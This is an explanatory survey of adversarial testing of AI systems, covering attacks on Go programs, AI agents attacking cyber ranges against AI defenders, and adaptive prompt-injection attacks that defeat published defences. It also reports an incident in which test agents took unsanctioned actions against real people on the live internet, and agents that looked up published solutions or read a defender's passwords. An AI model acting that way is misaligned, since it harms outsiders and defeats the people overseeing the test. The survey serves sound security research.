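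Balduzzi and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed two ways to deal with cycles. Multidimensional Elo gives each player a rating for overall strength plus extra numbers that describe cyclic results. Nash averaging treats the table of results as a game in which two imaginary players each choose an agent, and the payoff depends on how the chosen agents do against each other. The method finds an equilibrium mixture of agents (the most even one, if there are several) and scores each agent by its average result against that mixture.

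In the example with the twin, the equilibrium is to choose A one third of the time, B one third, and C or its twin the remaining third. All four players then score zero, as A, B and C did before the twin joined. Adding copies of an agent therefore can't change the ranking. The same method works when one side chooses an agent and the other chooses a task. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to Atari video games, humans tied with the best agents of the time, which suggested to them that AI had not yet surpassed people on those games.

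*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that someone can still manipulate multidimensional Elo ratings by adding copies of agents. Nash averaging avoids this but may judge agents on just a few tasks, even when there is data on many more. The assessor also can't give important tasks more weight, because a task that appears ten times counts the same as one that appears once.

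Nash averaging would rank KataGo, the ring adversary and a novice who beats the adversary as equals if they were the only players in the table. That ranking is reasonable if opponents can choose whichever strategy suits them, since each player loses to one of the others, but it would be useless to somebody who wants a program to study Go with. No single ranking can serve both purposes, so an assessor has to decide which opponents matter before choosing how to average over them.

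### Searching for the opponent that wins most

An assessor who cares about the worst case can train an opponent to beat the system, as Wang and colleagues did, instead of averaging its results over a pool of opponents. This is called approximate best-response testing. Finbarr Timbers and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time and used it on a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games. Their trained opponent won 90 percent of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65 percent when AlphaZero searched with 800 visits.

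These searches take a lot of computation because each one involves training a new player. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that takes less computation because it needs no training. MADRID looks for situations that an agent handles badly. It doesn't depend on how the agent works internally, so an assessor could use it on many kinds of system.

Any opponent that a search finds gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the best possible opponent does at least as well. The bound is v − u, where v is the value of the game and u is the system's average score against the opponent found. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, v is 0.5. KataGo won 2.7 percent of its games against the ring adversary at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability there is at least 0.5 − 0.027 = 0.473, close to the maximum of 0.5.

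The bound can also fail to reveal an obvious flaw. The defender from the ninth round won 58 percent of its games at 65,536 visits, which makes v − u negative. Exploitability is never negative, so this result adds nothing to the bound. But the opponent was still using a ring attack, and it is unlikely to have won 42 percent of games against a superhuman program by playing good Go. A stronger player who set the same trap and played well when it failed might win more than half. An assessor therefore needs to examine how the opponent wins as well as how often.

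An assessor can learn even less from a failed search for a winning adversary, because the search itself may be at fault. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did relatively poorly against the defenders they had trained on. An assessor who had stopped at any of those rounds might have concluded that KataGo was now fairly safe. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer, could beat all of those defenders, even when they searched deeply for each move.

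## How much does active opposition change what an AI system can do?

A defender can make an attack fail without changing the attacker's ability, but many tests of AI hacking have no defender. They let an agent break into one machine after another on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack or defence.

### Attacks on unguarded networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for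 the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3. With so few runs, that rise could easily be luck. But the later version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. Scores were still rising when the models reached the limit on how much text they could process, so a higher limit would probably have produced more completions.

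AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the test ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and the tests did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI also expects ranges without defences to become so easy that they no longer distinguish between the best attackers.

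AISI said it would build ranges with monitoring and real-time response. In a later comparison that included open-weight models, which anyone can download, it noted that its ranges still lacked defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts.

### What alarms would change

AISI came closer to testing AI agents against a guarded target when it had them attack a copy of its own cloud research platform, with the same detection systems as the original. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how one model found a way to reach other researchers' data by combining five separate steps, for less than £150. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour.

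AISI wanted to find flaws, so nobody was trying to stop the agents. We therefore can't tell from the exercise whether a security team would have acted on the alerts in time. It still shows that an organisation can have an alert system and be nearly unprotected against this kind of attacker.

A working alarm matters most in a long attack. Suppose an agent completes a 32-step attack in 60 percent of runs when nobody is watching. If each step has an independent 5 percent chance of alerting a defender who immediately ends the attack, the agent gets through all 32 steps unnoticed with probability

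0.95^32 ≈ 0.19,

and completes the attack in only about 12 percent of runs. With a 1 percent chance per step, it completes about 43 percent. The undefended test would therefore greatly overstate the threat to the first network. It would still be about right for a network where the alarms never go off or nobody reads them, and there are many such networks.

This calculation assumes that the agent would behave the same way if alarms had consequences. Undefended tests don't penalise alerts, so an agent may set them off simply because noisier methods are faster. It might be quieter if the test penalised them.

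Some evidence suggests that a model can get better at breaking into systems without getting better at avoiding detection. Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of short challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success rose from 94 to 100 percent in simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 percent in finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51 to 52 percent in evasion. The set had just 22 challenges across the three areas, so the evasion scores come from very few tasks.

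Hardened software has fixed protections that make its flaws difficult to exploit, but unlike an active defender, it doesn't respond to what the attacker does. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), however, describes tests in which the model found its own way through the protections of a widely used browser and a hardened operating system. It had the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The browser attack took 29 hours, plus another 12 to adapt it to the official release, which had some of the usual protections that the first version lacked.

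A live defender would probably have made little difference to those 41 hours of work, because anyone who wants to find flaws in a popular browser can practise on their own copy, out of the defender's sight. Active opposition matters more once the attacker has to explore somebody else's network, where each wrong move could alert the owner.

### The same networks with and without defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of opposition by having Claude Opus 4.6 attack several networks without an AI defender, then attack some of them again while one tried to protect them. They summarise the result as a fall in attacker success from 41–100 percent to 0–55 percent.

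Those two ranges don't cover the same tests. The 41 percent is an overall figure for eight networks of 2 to 30 computers, but the defenders protected only two of them, one with 6 computers and one with 30. On each network, the attacker had an hour to capture "flags", pieces of data the designers had placed on the machines. The table shows how many it captured under different defences.

| Defence | 6-computer network | 30-computer network |
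|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender guarding one computer | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate defender on every computer | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender with control of every computer | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

When the defender guarded one computer, the attacker still captured 60 to 70 percent of the flags, which is above the 0–55 percent range in the summary. On the smaller network, the attacker switched to an identical, unguarded server, much as the attacker in the two-target game moves to the unguarded target. On the larger network, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried placing the defender in three positions. One was on a database that the attacker never reached even without a defence, so the defender there had no attack to stop.

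A single defender controlling every computer worked as well as 30 separate ones and cost between $1.31 and $6.41 per session. It also didn't need to be a leading model. A smaller model, alias2-mini, captured no flags as the attacker but prevented every capture when it controlled the whole network. Defence was easier here because the defender already had information about the network and could apply standard protections, while the attacker had to discover everything.

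But the perfect scores on the 30-computer network came from defenders blocking traffic so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. Disconnecting the servers would have protected them equally well. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted captured flags and did not measure whether anybody could still use the network.

Two larger exercises came from CYBER RANGES, a company that trains military and government clients. One simulated a company, and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender had a 30-minute head start, a description of the network and the administrators' passwords. The table shows how many computers the attacker took over completely and how long each attempt lasted.

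| Exercise | No defender | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 11 in 4 h 11 min | 6 in 12 h 9 min | 11 in 4 h 45 min |
| Healthcare provider and agency | 16 in about 48 h | 0 in 6 h 53 min | 0 in 4 h 39 min |

In the company exercise, the Opus 4.6 defender made the attack take about three times as long, but the attacker still gained control of the accounts for the whole network. The defender had changed the main passwords without securing the monitoring system that recorded the changes. The attacker took 6 computers, down from 11 in an undefended run, but this drop is weak evidence of the defender's effect. In another undefended run, the attacker also took only 6, partly because some workstations crashed.

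In the other exercise, the attacker took no computers against either defender, but it had far less time than it did without one. Undefended, it took 16 computers over several sessions but only 3 in the first, which lasted a little over four hours, so a fairer comparison is 3 against 0. The Opus 4.6 defender probably deserves credit for its result, because it noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The alias2-mini defender put its main protections on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. In that case, the attacker was stopped mostly by strong passwords and other existing protections that had also been there in the undefended sessions.

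Each pairing of defender and exercise was run only once. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that defenders vary from run to run, which single runs can't measure. They also note that the attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so the tests probably overestimate how easily a defender would detect a more careful attacker.

The authors also have a commercial interest in the results, since all of them work for CYBER RANGES or for Alias Robotics, the company behind alias2-mini. This may explain why the paper's summary highlights that alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 in the company exercise. However, alias2-mini later locked itself out of its own machine, and the attacker took as many computers as it had with no defender.

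These results are good evidence that a well-prepared defender can stop an attack that would otherwise succeed. They are much weaker evidence about how often this would happen, and the 0–55 percent range shouldn't be treated as an estimate for real networks.

### Counting the cost of defence

A defender that shuts everything down will always score well on a test that counts only successful attacks. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, avoided this problem by also penalizing defenders for the disruption they caused. They collected data from 134 two-hour episodes on a 37-machine cyber range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency.

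The defender could switch a machine off or cut it off from other parts of the network. At each step, it was penalized for every machine the attacker controlled, based on how sensitive the machine was. It was also penalized for every machine it had disabled, based on how badly people needed it, with half the penalty if the machine was cut off rather than switched off. Simulated employees sent emails, opened files and used internal websites, and some of this ordinary activity set off false alarms.

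The attacker was an automated tool with two settings. On the "guided" setting, it took the fastest route to a payroll server, while on the "exploratory" setting it chose its targets more randomly. Nyberg and colleagues compared a fixed rule that responded to every relevant alert, two agents trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and five people experienced in analysing security logs. One of the two agents was trained with occasional false and missing alerts. The table shows average penalties with the simulated employees present, so lower numbers are better.

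| Defender | Exploratory: damage from attack | Exploratory: total cost | Guided: damage from attack | Guided: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 10,875 | 2,883 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule | 2,050 | 12,157 | 1,479 | 9,525 |
| Trained agent | 1,815 | 14,270 | 1,435 | 13,205 |
| Agent trained with false alerts | 3,032 | 8,597 | 1,655 | 5,812 |
| People | 1,806 | 2,875 | 2,141 | 2,956 |

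The first trained agent prevented 83 percent of the damage from the exploratory attacker, but it disabled so many machines that total losses were 31 percent higher than with no defender. Against the guided attacker, doing nothing beat every automated defender and was about as good as having a person in charge. That attacker took over few valuable machines, so there was little damage to prevent.

The people did best against the exploratory attacker because they reacted to far fewer false alarms, although only two people faced it. The guided attacker did more damage against the fixed rule and the first trained agent when the simulated employees were at work, perhaps because these defenders spent time responding to innocent activity. A range without ordinary users would miss both effects.

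The ranking depends on how much an hour of lost service matters compared with a stolen file, and this network's designers prioritized keeping services running. For the agent trained with false alerts to be worth having against the guided attacker, damage from the attack would have had to count about 3.4 times as much as it did. That weighting could well be right for a hospital's patient records. Under Nyberg and colleagues' scoring, though, a defender that made every server unreachable would usually score very badly.

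### Whose ability does a defended score measure?

In the company exercise, Opus 4.6 took over 6 computers against one defender and 11 against another, so neither number measures only the attacker's ability. A score from a defended range also depends on the defender's model, instructions, access and head start. Without faking any results, someone could make a new model look harmless by choosing a very strong defender, or make a defensive product look effective by choosing a weak attacker.

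Players in an ordinary capture-the-flag contest break into a target that doesn't react, whereas those in an attack-and-defence contest attack each other's systems while protecting their own, so each side's result depends on the other. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Francesco Balassone and others ran AI attackers and defenders at the same time in such contests and found no statistically significant difference in how well the two did. This doesn't show that attack and defence are equally easy, because a study with too few contests can miss a real difference. Nobody can repeat the study exactly, because the company that ran the contest platform has closed it.

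Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see an advantage in attackers and defenders being able to use the same models. As models improve, an undefended range becomes easy, but a defended one stays difficult because its defenders improve too. That would keep the test useful for comparing models, but it could hide progress. Suppose this year's attacker wins half its attacks against this year's defender, and next year's attacker wins half against next year's defender. The score would be the same in both years, even if next year's attacker could beat this year's defender 95 percent of the time. In that case, every organisation that hadn't upgraded its defences would be in much more danger than before.

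Testers can deal with this by keeping old defenders and running each new attacker against them as well as against the latest one. They should also include an undefended range, which represents organisations with no effective defence. The drop in an attacker's success between the undefended and defended tests measures how much a particular defender helps, and a rise in success against the same old defender measures how much the attacker has improved.

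### A cost of realism

Making a test more like the real world can also make it more dangerous. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It gave the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet aimed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

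AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only alert people prevented it by stopping the agents. These people were outsiders who had never agreed to take part in a test. AISI's own security team noticed unusual traffic about three days after the behaviour began, and contained it within about an hour.

Realism was only part of the cause. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear to have no solution within its limits, although agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and says it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. It is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

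The incident also affects what the runs can measure. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so some of the runs were not independent. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had similar problems on a smaller scale. In one trial, the attacker read the defender's instructions, including passwords, because both agents worked from the same machine. In another, an agent appeared to capture 19 of 27 flags, but only 14 of the captures were legitimate because it had looked up published solutions.

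Separating the agents and cutting off the internet prevents this, but it also removes routes that a real attacker might use. A tester has to decide which of those routes matter enough to imitate and build safe copies of them inside the range.

### Cars, robots and weapons

Opponents can also interfere with machines that move. An enemy may jam a drone's signals or use decoys to confuse its cameras, and the drone has to cope in flight. The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, therefore calls for testing to show that such weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries using realistic countermeasures.

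DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded two programmes on attacks against AI systems. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) developed defences against deceptive inputs, such as altered images, and shared tools for testing them. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to create a team that can attack military AI systems under operational conditions, so that the armed forces find the weaknesses before an enemy does. The shift from shared testing tools to a dedicated attacking team makes sense because a team can change its attacks in response to a new defence, unlike a fixed collection of altered images. Militaries have good reason to keep the results of such tests secret, so civilian simulations are easier to examine.

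In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (October 2026), Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues had AI attackers and an AI defender adapt to each other on a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot. In each of eight rounds, five attackers wrote programs to stop the machine from completing its task, and one defender wrote a program to protect it from all five. The programs then ran unchanged, and before the next round each side could study the results and the opponent's code. The attackers could already send messages inside the machine's software, so the experiments don't show how hard it would be to break in.

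The car had to drive 60 metres along an empty road. It reached the end in 18 of 40 matches, ran out of time in 16 and crashed in 6. In the second round, it ran out of time against all five attackers. The defender then added a backup driver that could take control of the car. In the third round the car beat all five attackers, so the defence would have looked perfect if the experiment had ended there. In the fourth round, one attacker deliberately created the conditions in which the backup driver was programmed to stand down, and the car crashed.

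Benaharon and colleagues used a more informative design for the humanoid, which had to walk three metres. They tested it in four conditions: with neither program, with the defence alone, with each attack alone, and with both together. If q_C is the quality of the walk with neither program, q_A is its quality under attack, and q_J is its quality with both, then the share of the lost performance that the defence restores is

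(q_J − q_A) / (q_C − q_A).

If an attack lowers the quality from 1 to 0.2 and the defence brings it back to 0.6, the defence has restored half of what was lost. Testing the defence without an attack also matters, because a robot that stays still could be very hard to knock over but fail at its task.

The robot completed all 16 walks in which it was not attacked, including the 8 with the defence running, so the defence itself did no harm. Without the defence, attacks stopped the robot in 30 of 40 trials. When Benaharon and colleagues repeated each of those 30 attacks three times with the defence running, the robot completed only 11 of 90 walks. The attacks therefore reduced the robot's success far more than the defence restored it.

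The other ten attacks did nothing to the undefended robot, yet with the defence running it completed only 14 of 30 walks under those attacks. Each attack had just one trial without the defence, so some of the ten may have been dangerous attacks that happened to fail. The attackers may also have studied the defence and exploited it, as they had with the car's backup driver, since a defence adds software that can have its own weaknesses.

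The scoring method gave the defender little reason to fix this. When scoring the defender, Benaharon and colleagues ignored attacks that failed against the undefended robot, and their formula treats a defence that makes things worse the same as one that has no effect. They ran only one series of eight rounds for each machine, so another series might have gone quite differently. They also didn't run the attacks on the car without the defence, so nobody can tell how many of its 18 successful drives were due to the defender.

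## Why do tests with fixed attacks overstate safety?

The attackers of the simulated car and robot started with access to the machine's software, but someone who wants to misdirect an email assistant may only need to send it an email containing hidden instructions. The software developer Simon Willison named this problem "prompt injection" in 2022.

The weakness arises because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of every document the agent opens all reach the language model in one stream of text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with an older flaw in databases. Websites used to paste a visitor's input into a command, and the database would run whatever the visitor had typed. Programmers solved this by setting the structure of the command before adding the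 input, so that the database no longer treated the input as part of the command, rather than by getting better at spotting hostile input. Natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from information, so this fix doesn't work inside a language model.

Refusing to cooperate doesn't solve prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the model can decline the harmful request. In a prompt injection, the user's request is legitimate, and the agent usually needs the rest of the document to carry it out. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates a defence by its attack success rate, which is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and by how often the agent finishes the user's task, both under attack and without one.

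An agent that reads strangers' text works in an adversarial environment, because anyone who can post a hotel review or send a calendar invitation can give it text, see whether the text had any effect, and try again with different wording. Attackers gain more when the agent can do more, since an injection that would make a chatbot give a bad answer could make an agent send a payment or delete a file. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) makes this point about a browser agent that can click and type as its user would.

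### Testing in the wrong order

A static test uses attacks written in advance and doesn't adapt them to the defence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes AgentDojo, the best-known test bed for prompt injection. AgentDojo simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a team chat, and combines ordinary requests with attackers' goals in over 900 ways. After each run, a program inspects the simulated accounts and files to see whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. Although the agent's surroundings change as it acts, the ready-made attacks stay the same whatever the defence.

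A test with fixed attacks reverses the real order of moves, because the attacker commits before the defender. After release, the attacker moves second, which Goodfellow calls extremely difficult for the defender. Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, because many designs are public and others leak.

Let s(a, d) be the share of tasks on which attack a succeeds against defence d. A static test with n fixed attacks reports the average,

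(1/n) × sum of s(a, d) over the n attacks,

while an attacker who knows or learns what works gets

max over a of s(a, d),

where a can be any attack within the attacker's reach, including ones that nobody had written at the time of the test. A filter that stops 99 of 100 known attacks scores 1 percent on the static test, but an attacker can keep using the hundredth.

Researchers learned this earlier from images altered to fool classifiers. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting such images. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two later studies. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues showed that many defences that scored well against fixed attacks failed once the attack took the defence into account. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. An adaptive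 test can therefore also overstate safety if the attacker is too weak.

### Twelve defences, searched for weaknesses

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations did the same with language models. They tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. Some defences added instructions to the model's prompt, some retrained the model on known attacks, some used a second model to screen text, and some relied on a check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about.

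Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker, each of which proposed an attack, observed the result and revised the attack. One used calculations on the target model's internal numbers to choose its changes. Another was a language model that learned from rewards. A third had a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising attempts, with up to 800 tries per task. The fourth was a public contest in which over 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

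The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks which parts of the text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues report success rates as low as 1 percent against these defences with AgentDojo's fixed attack, but above 95 percent against both with the rewriting search.

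That contrast depends on the model behind the defence. The table shows attack success rates for two models on 80 AgentDojo tasks.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (screening model) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
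| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The 1 percent figure comes from testing Spotlighting on a third model, Meta SecAlign, which its developers had already trained to resist injections. The search also succeeded on 99 percent of tasks with that model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made almost no difference to either attack.

Static tests can also fail to show whether a defence helps. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it could not have distinguished a good defence from a useless one. The search's success rate fell from 75 percent to 47 percent with Spotlighting, so the defence appeared to help but left the model vulnerable, and the fixed attack revealed neither. Results vary a lot from one search to the next, so the true benefit may be smaller.

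PIGuard held up better than most of the defences, but some of its apparent strength may come from blocking too much. With no attack under way, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without PIGuard and only 39 percent when PIGuard screened what the model read.

Keeping MELON's workings secret helped only a little. On the model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded on 76 percent of tasks when the attacker knew nothing about how MELON worked, and on 95 percent when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

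People were still the best attackers. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. The comparison favours the people, since many of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. But the best individual contestant who tried all 29 also did better than the search, with 75 percent.

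Nasr and colleagues warn against using their numbers to rank the defences, because they chose different attacks and benchmarks for different defences. Their results are much better evidence that the original tests were too weak than that one defence is worse than another.

### What a cheap attacker can do

Most criminals don't have a research team or complete knowledge of the defence. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to test agents against a more ordinary attacker, who doesn't know which defence the agent uses or what the user will ask, and learns only how often each attempt works. A language model has six rounds to study the earlier results and write new attacks, each of which has to work across several user requests.

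Even this attacker did far better than the fixed attack against some of the ten defences. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate rose from 0 to 28 percent against PIGuard and from 12.6 to 33.4 percent against DataFilter, another filter. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the new attacks succeeded against PIGuard only 4.6 percent of the time. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack worked 0.3 percent of the time with no defence, so almost any defence tested only on that model would have scored almost perfectly.

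AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the fixed attack, mostly against weak defences. Ma and colleagues required every new attack to differ from the known attacks that the search started with, so the search could not reuse one that already worked. A real attacker can reuse old attacks, so a tester who runs both kinds should use the higher of the two success rates.

Attack success also depended on how much the user's request left to the material the agent would read. Ma and colleagues included some requests that spelled out everything, such as a change of address with the new address included. Others named the action but left the details to a document, such as paying the bill in a certain file. The most open requests told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as completing every task on a to-do list. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded in 17.3 percent of cases when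 the request spelled out everything and 54.2 percent when it left the action open. A benchmark made up mostly of precise requests can therefore make an agent look safer than it will be with users who delegate the details.

Comparisons between fixed and adaptive attacks can also exaggerate the difference in their success rates. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each of several defences on a small model. The average success rate was 21.7 percent for the fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for the adaptive ones. But they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable. Some of the increase may therefore come from the choice of cases.

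### Training on the attacks that worked

Developers often collect successful attacks and train the agent to resist them. The PIPETTE study tested whether an attack tool that finds more successful attacks produces a safer agent, as this practice seems to imply.

He and colleagues ran two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models on 560 practice tasks. PISmith looked much better on the model Qwen3-4B, where it succeeded at least once on 69 percent of the tasks, compared with 33 percent for RL-Hammer. He and colleagues then trained a fresh copy of each model on each tool's successful attacks, using either reinforcement learning or imitation, in which the model learns to act as it would have without the injection. They tested every trained model on 40 AgentDojo tasks with one fixed and two adaptive attacks that were not used in its training. The table shows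 the number of tasks on which the most successful of the three attacks worked against each model.

| Model and training method | Attacks from RL-Hammer | Attacks from PISmith | Tasks lost after RL-Hammer training | Tasks lost after PISmith training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 7,132 | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 4,282 | 7,132 | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
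| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 1,783 | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 1,671 | 1,783 | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

Training on the larger collection of attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. But three of the four differences are only one or two tasks, and on Llama-8B the collections were almost the same size. Only Qwen3-4B compares a large collection with a much smaller one, and there each collection gave the stronger defence once. The study is therefore weak evidence that more attacks make training worse, but better evidence that they don't reliably improve it, since 67 percent more attacks brought no consistent benefit.

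He et al. suspect that the tools kept rewording a few tricks. Both tools are meant to encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in the text, which a tool can increase without changing its approach. To check, He et al. had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, then measured how well the collected methods accounted for a set of unseen attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's collection for Qwen3-4B stopped improving at about 0.2. Their own tool, PIPETTE, which earns an extra reward for successful attacks that use a new method, reached about 0.6. Nobody has yet checked the language model's grading against human judgement.

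Adaptive attacks succeeded on at most 10 percent of 40 tasks against agents that He and colleagues trained with the complete PIPETTE method, across the three models they tested this way. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, the researchers chose those tasks because simple attacks already worked on them without a defence, so the rate on ordinary tasks could be lower. But the attacking model was small, and a better one might have succeeded on more tasks.

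The hardened Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 65 percent compared with 62. This matters because training can reduce successful attacks by making an agent less capable. After imitation training, Llama-8B was successfully attacked on only 6 or 8 of the 40 tasks, but it completed only about 16 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 40.

### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

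A collection of old attacks has the same weakness as a static test, even if it is varied. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers gained meaningful resistance only when their developers generated new attacks against the model throughout training, and then only to the kinds of attack they had used. (KataGo's nine rounds of retraining similarly taught it to beat the attackers it had met, but not the next one.)

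OpenAI has tried this on a large scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained together with a varied group of defending models, then used to harden GPT-5.6. OpenAI spent as much computing power on the attacker as on some of its largest post-training runs. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on a benchmark of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol had one sixth as many failures as GPT-5.5, a model from four months earlier. This ratio doesn't show how many attacks still succeed. The attacker also had less training on images and on attacks spread over several messages, so the gains may be smaller there.

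The attacker's reward must be chosen carefully in this kind of training. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together, mainly on harmful requests. They rewarded the attacker for getting the defender to answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, so the defender had to remain useful as well as safe. They decided against a zero-sum game because the attacker could have won just by making the defender produce gibberish.

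Models have become harder to attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attacks no longer worked on the leading models by mid-2025. Attacks from a large public contest now succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But people wrote those attacks for other models, so reusing them still only tests the newer models against fixed attacks.

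Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a stronger adaptive attacker made up of sixteen copies of a language model that worked in teams and shared notes. Each of their 100 scenarios gave the agent an ordinary task, and the attacker tried to make it take an unrelated but harmless action. Because that action was harmless, the agent couldn't pass just by spotting danger. The table shows how often the attackers succeeded within 150 attempts.

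| Defending model | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% |

Each column alone would lead to a different conclusion about Gemini 4 Argon. With either Flash model as the attacker, no attacks succeeded in 100 scenarios, even though the attacks adapted to the defender. With Argon as the attacker, attacks succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full budget of 320. An adaptive test can therefore also become outdated if a better attacking model arrives later.

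The table also shows progress in defence. The same Argon attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 97 percent of scenarios but against 3.8 Flash in only 66 percent. With the full budget, however, its success rate against 3.8 Flash rose to 90 percent. Much of the improvement was therefore that attacks took longer to succeed.

### Are these attackers realistic?

A developer might object that nobody will use sixteen cooperating agents to attack one person's calendar. Real attackers usually can't read the user's request or watch the agent's every action, and a provider may block an account that makes hundreds of suspicious attempts. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the protections that Google normally adds around its models.

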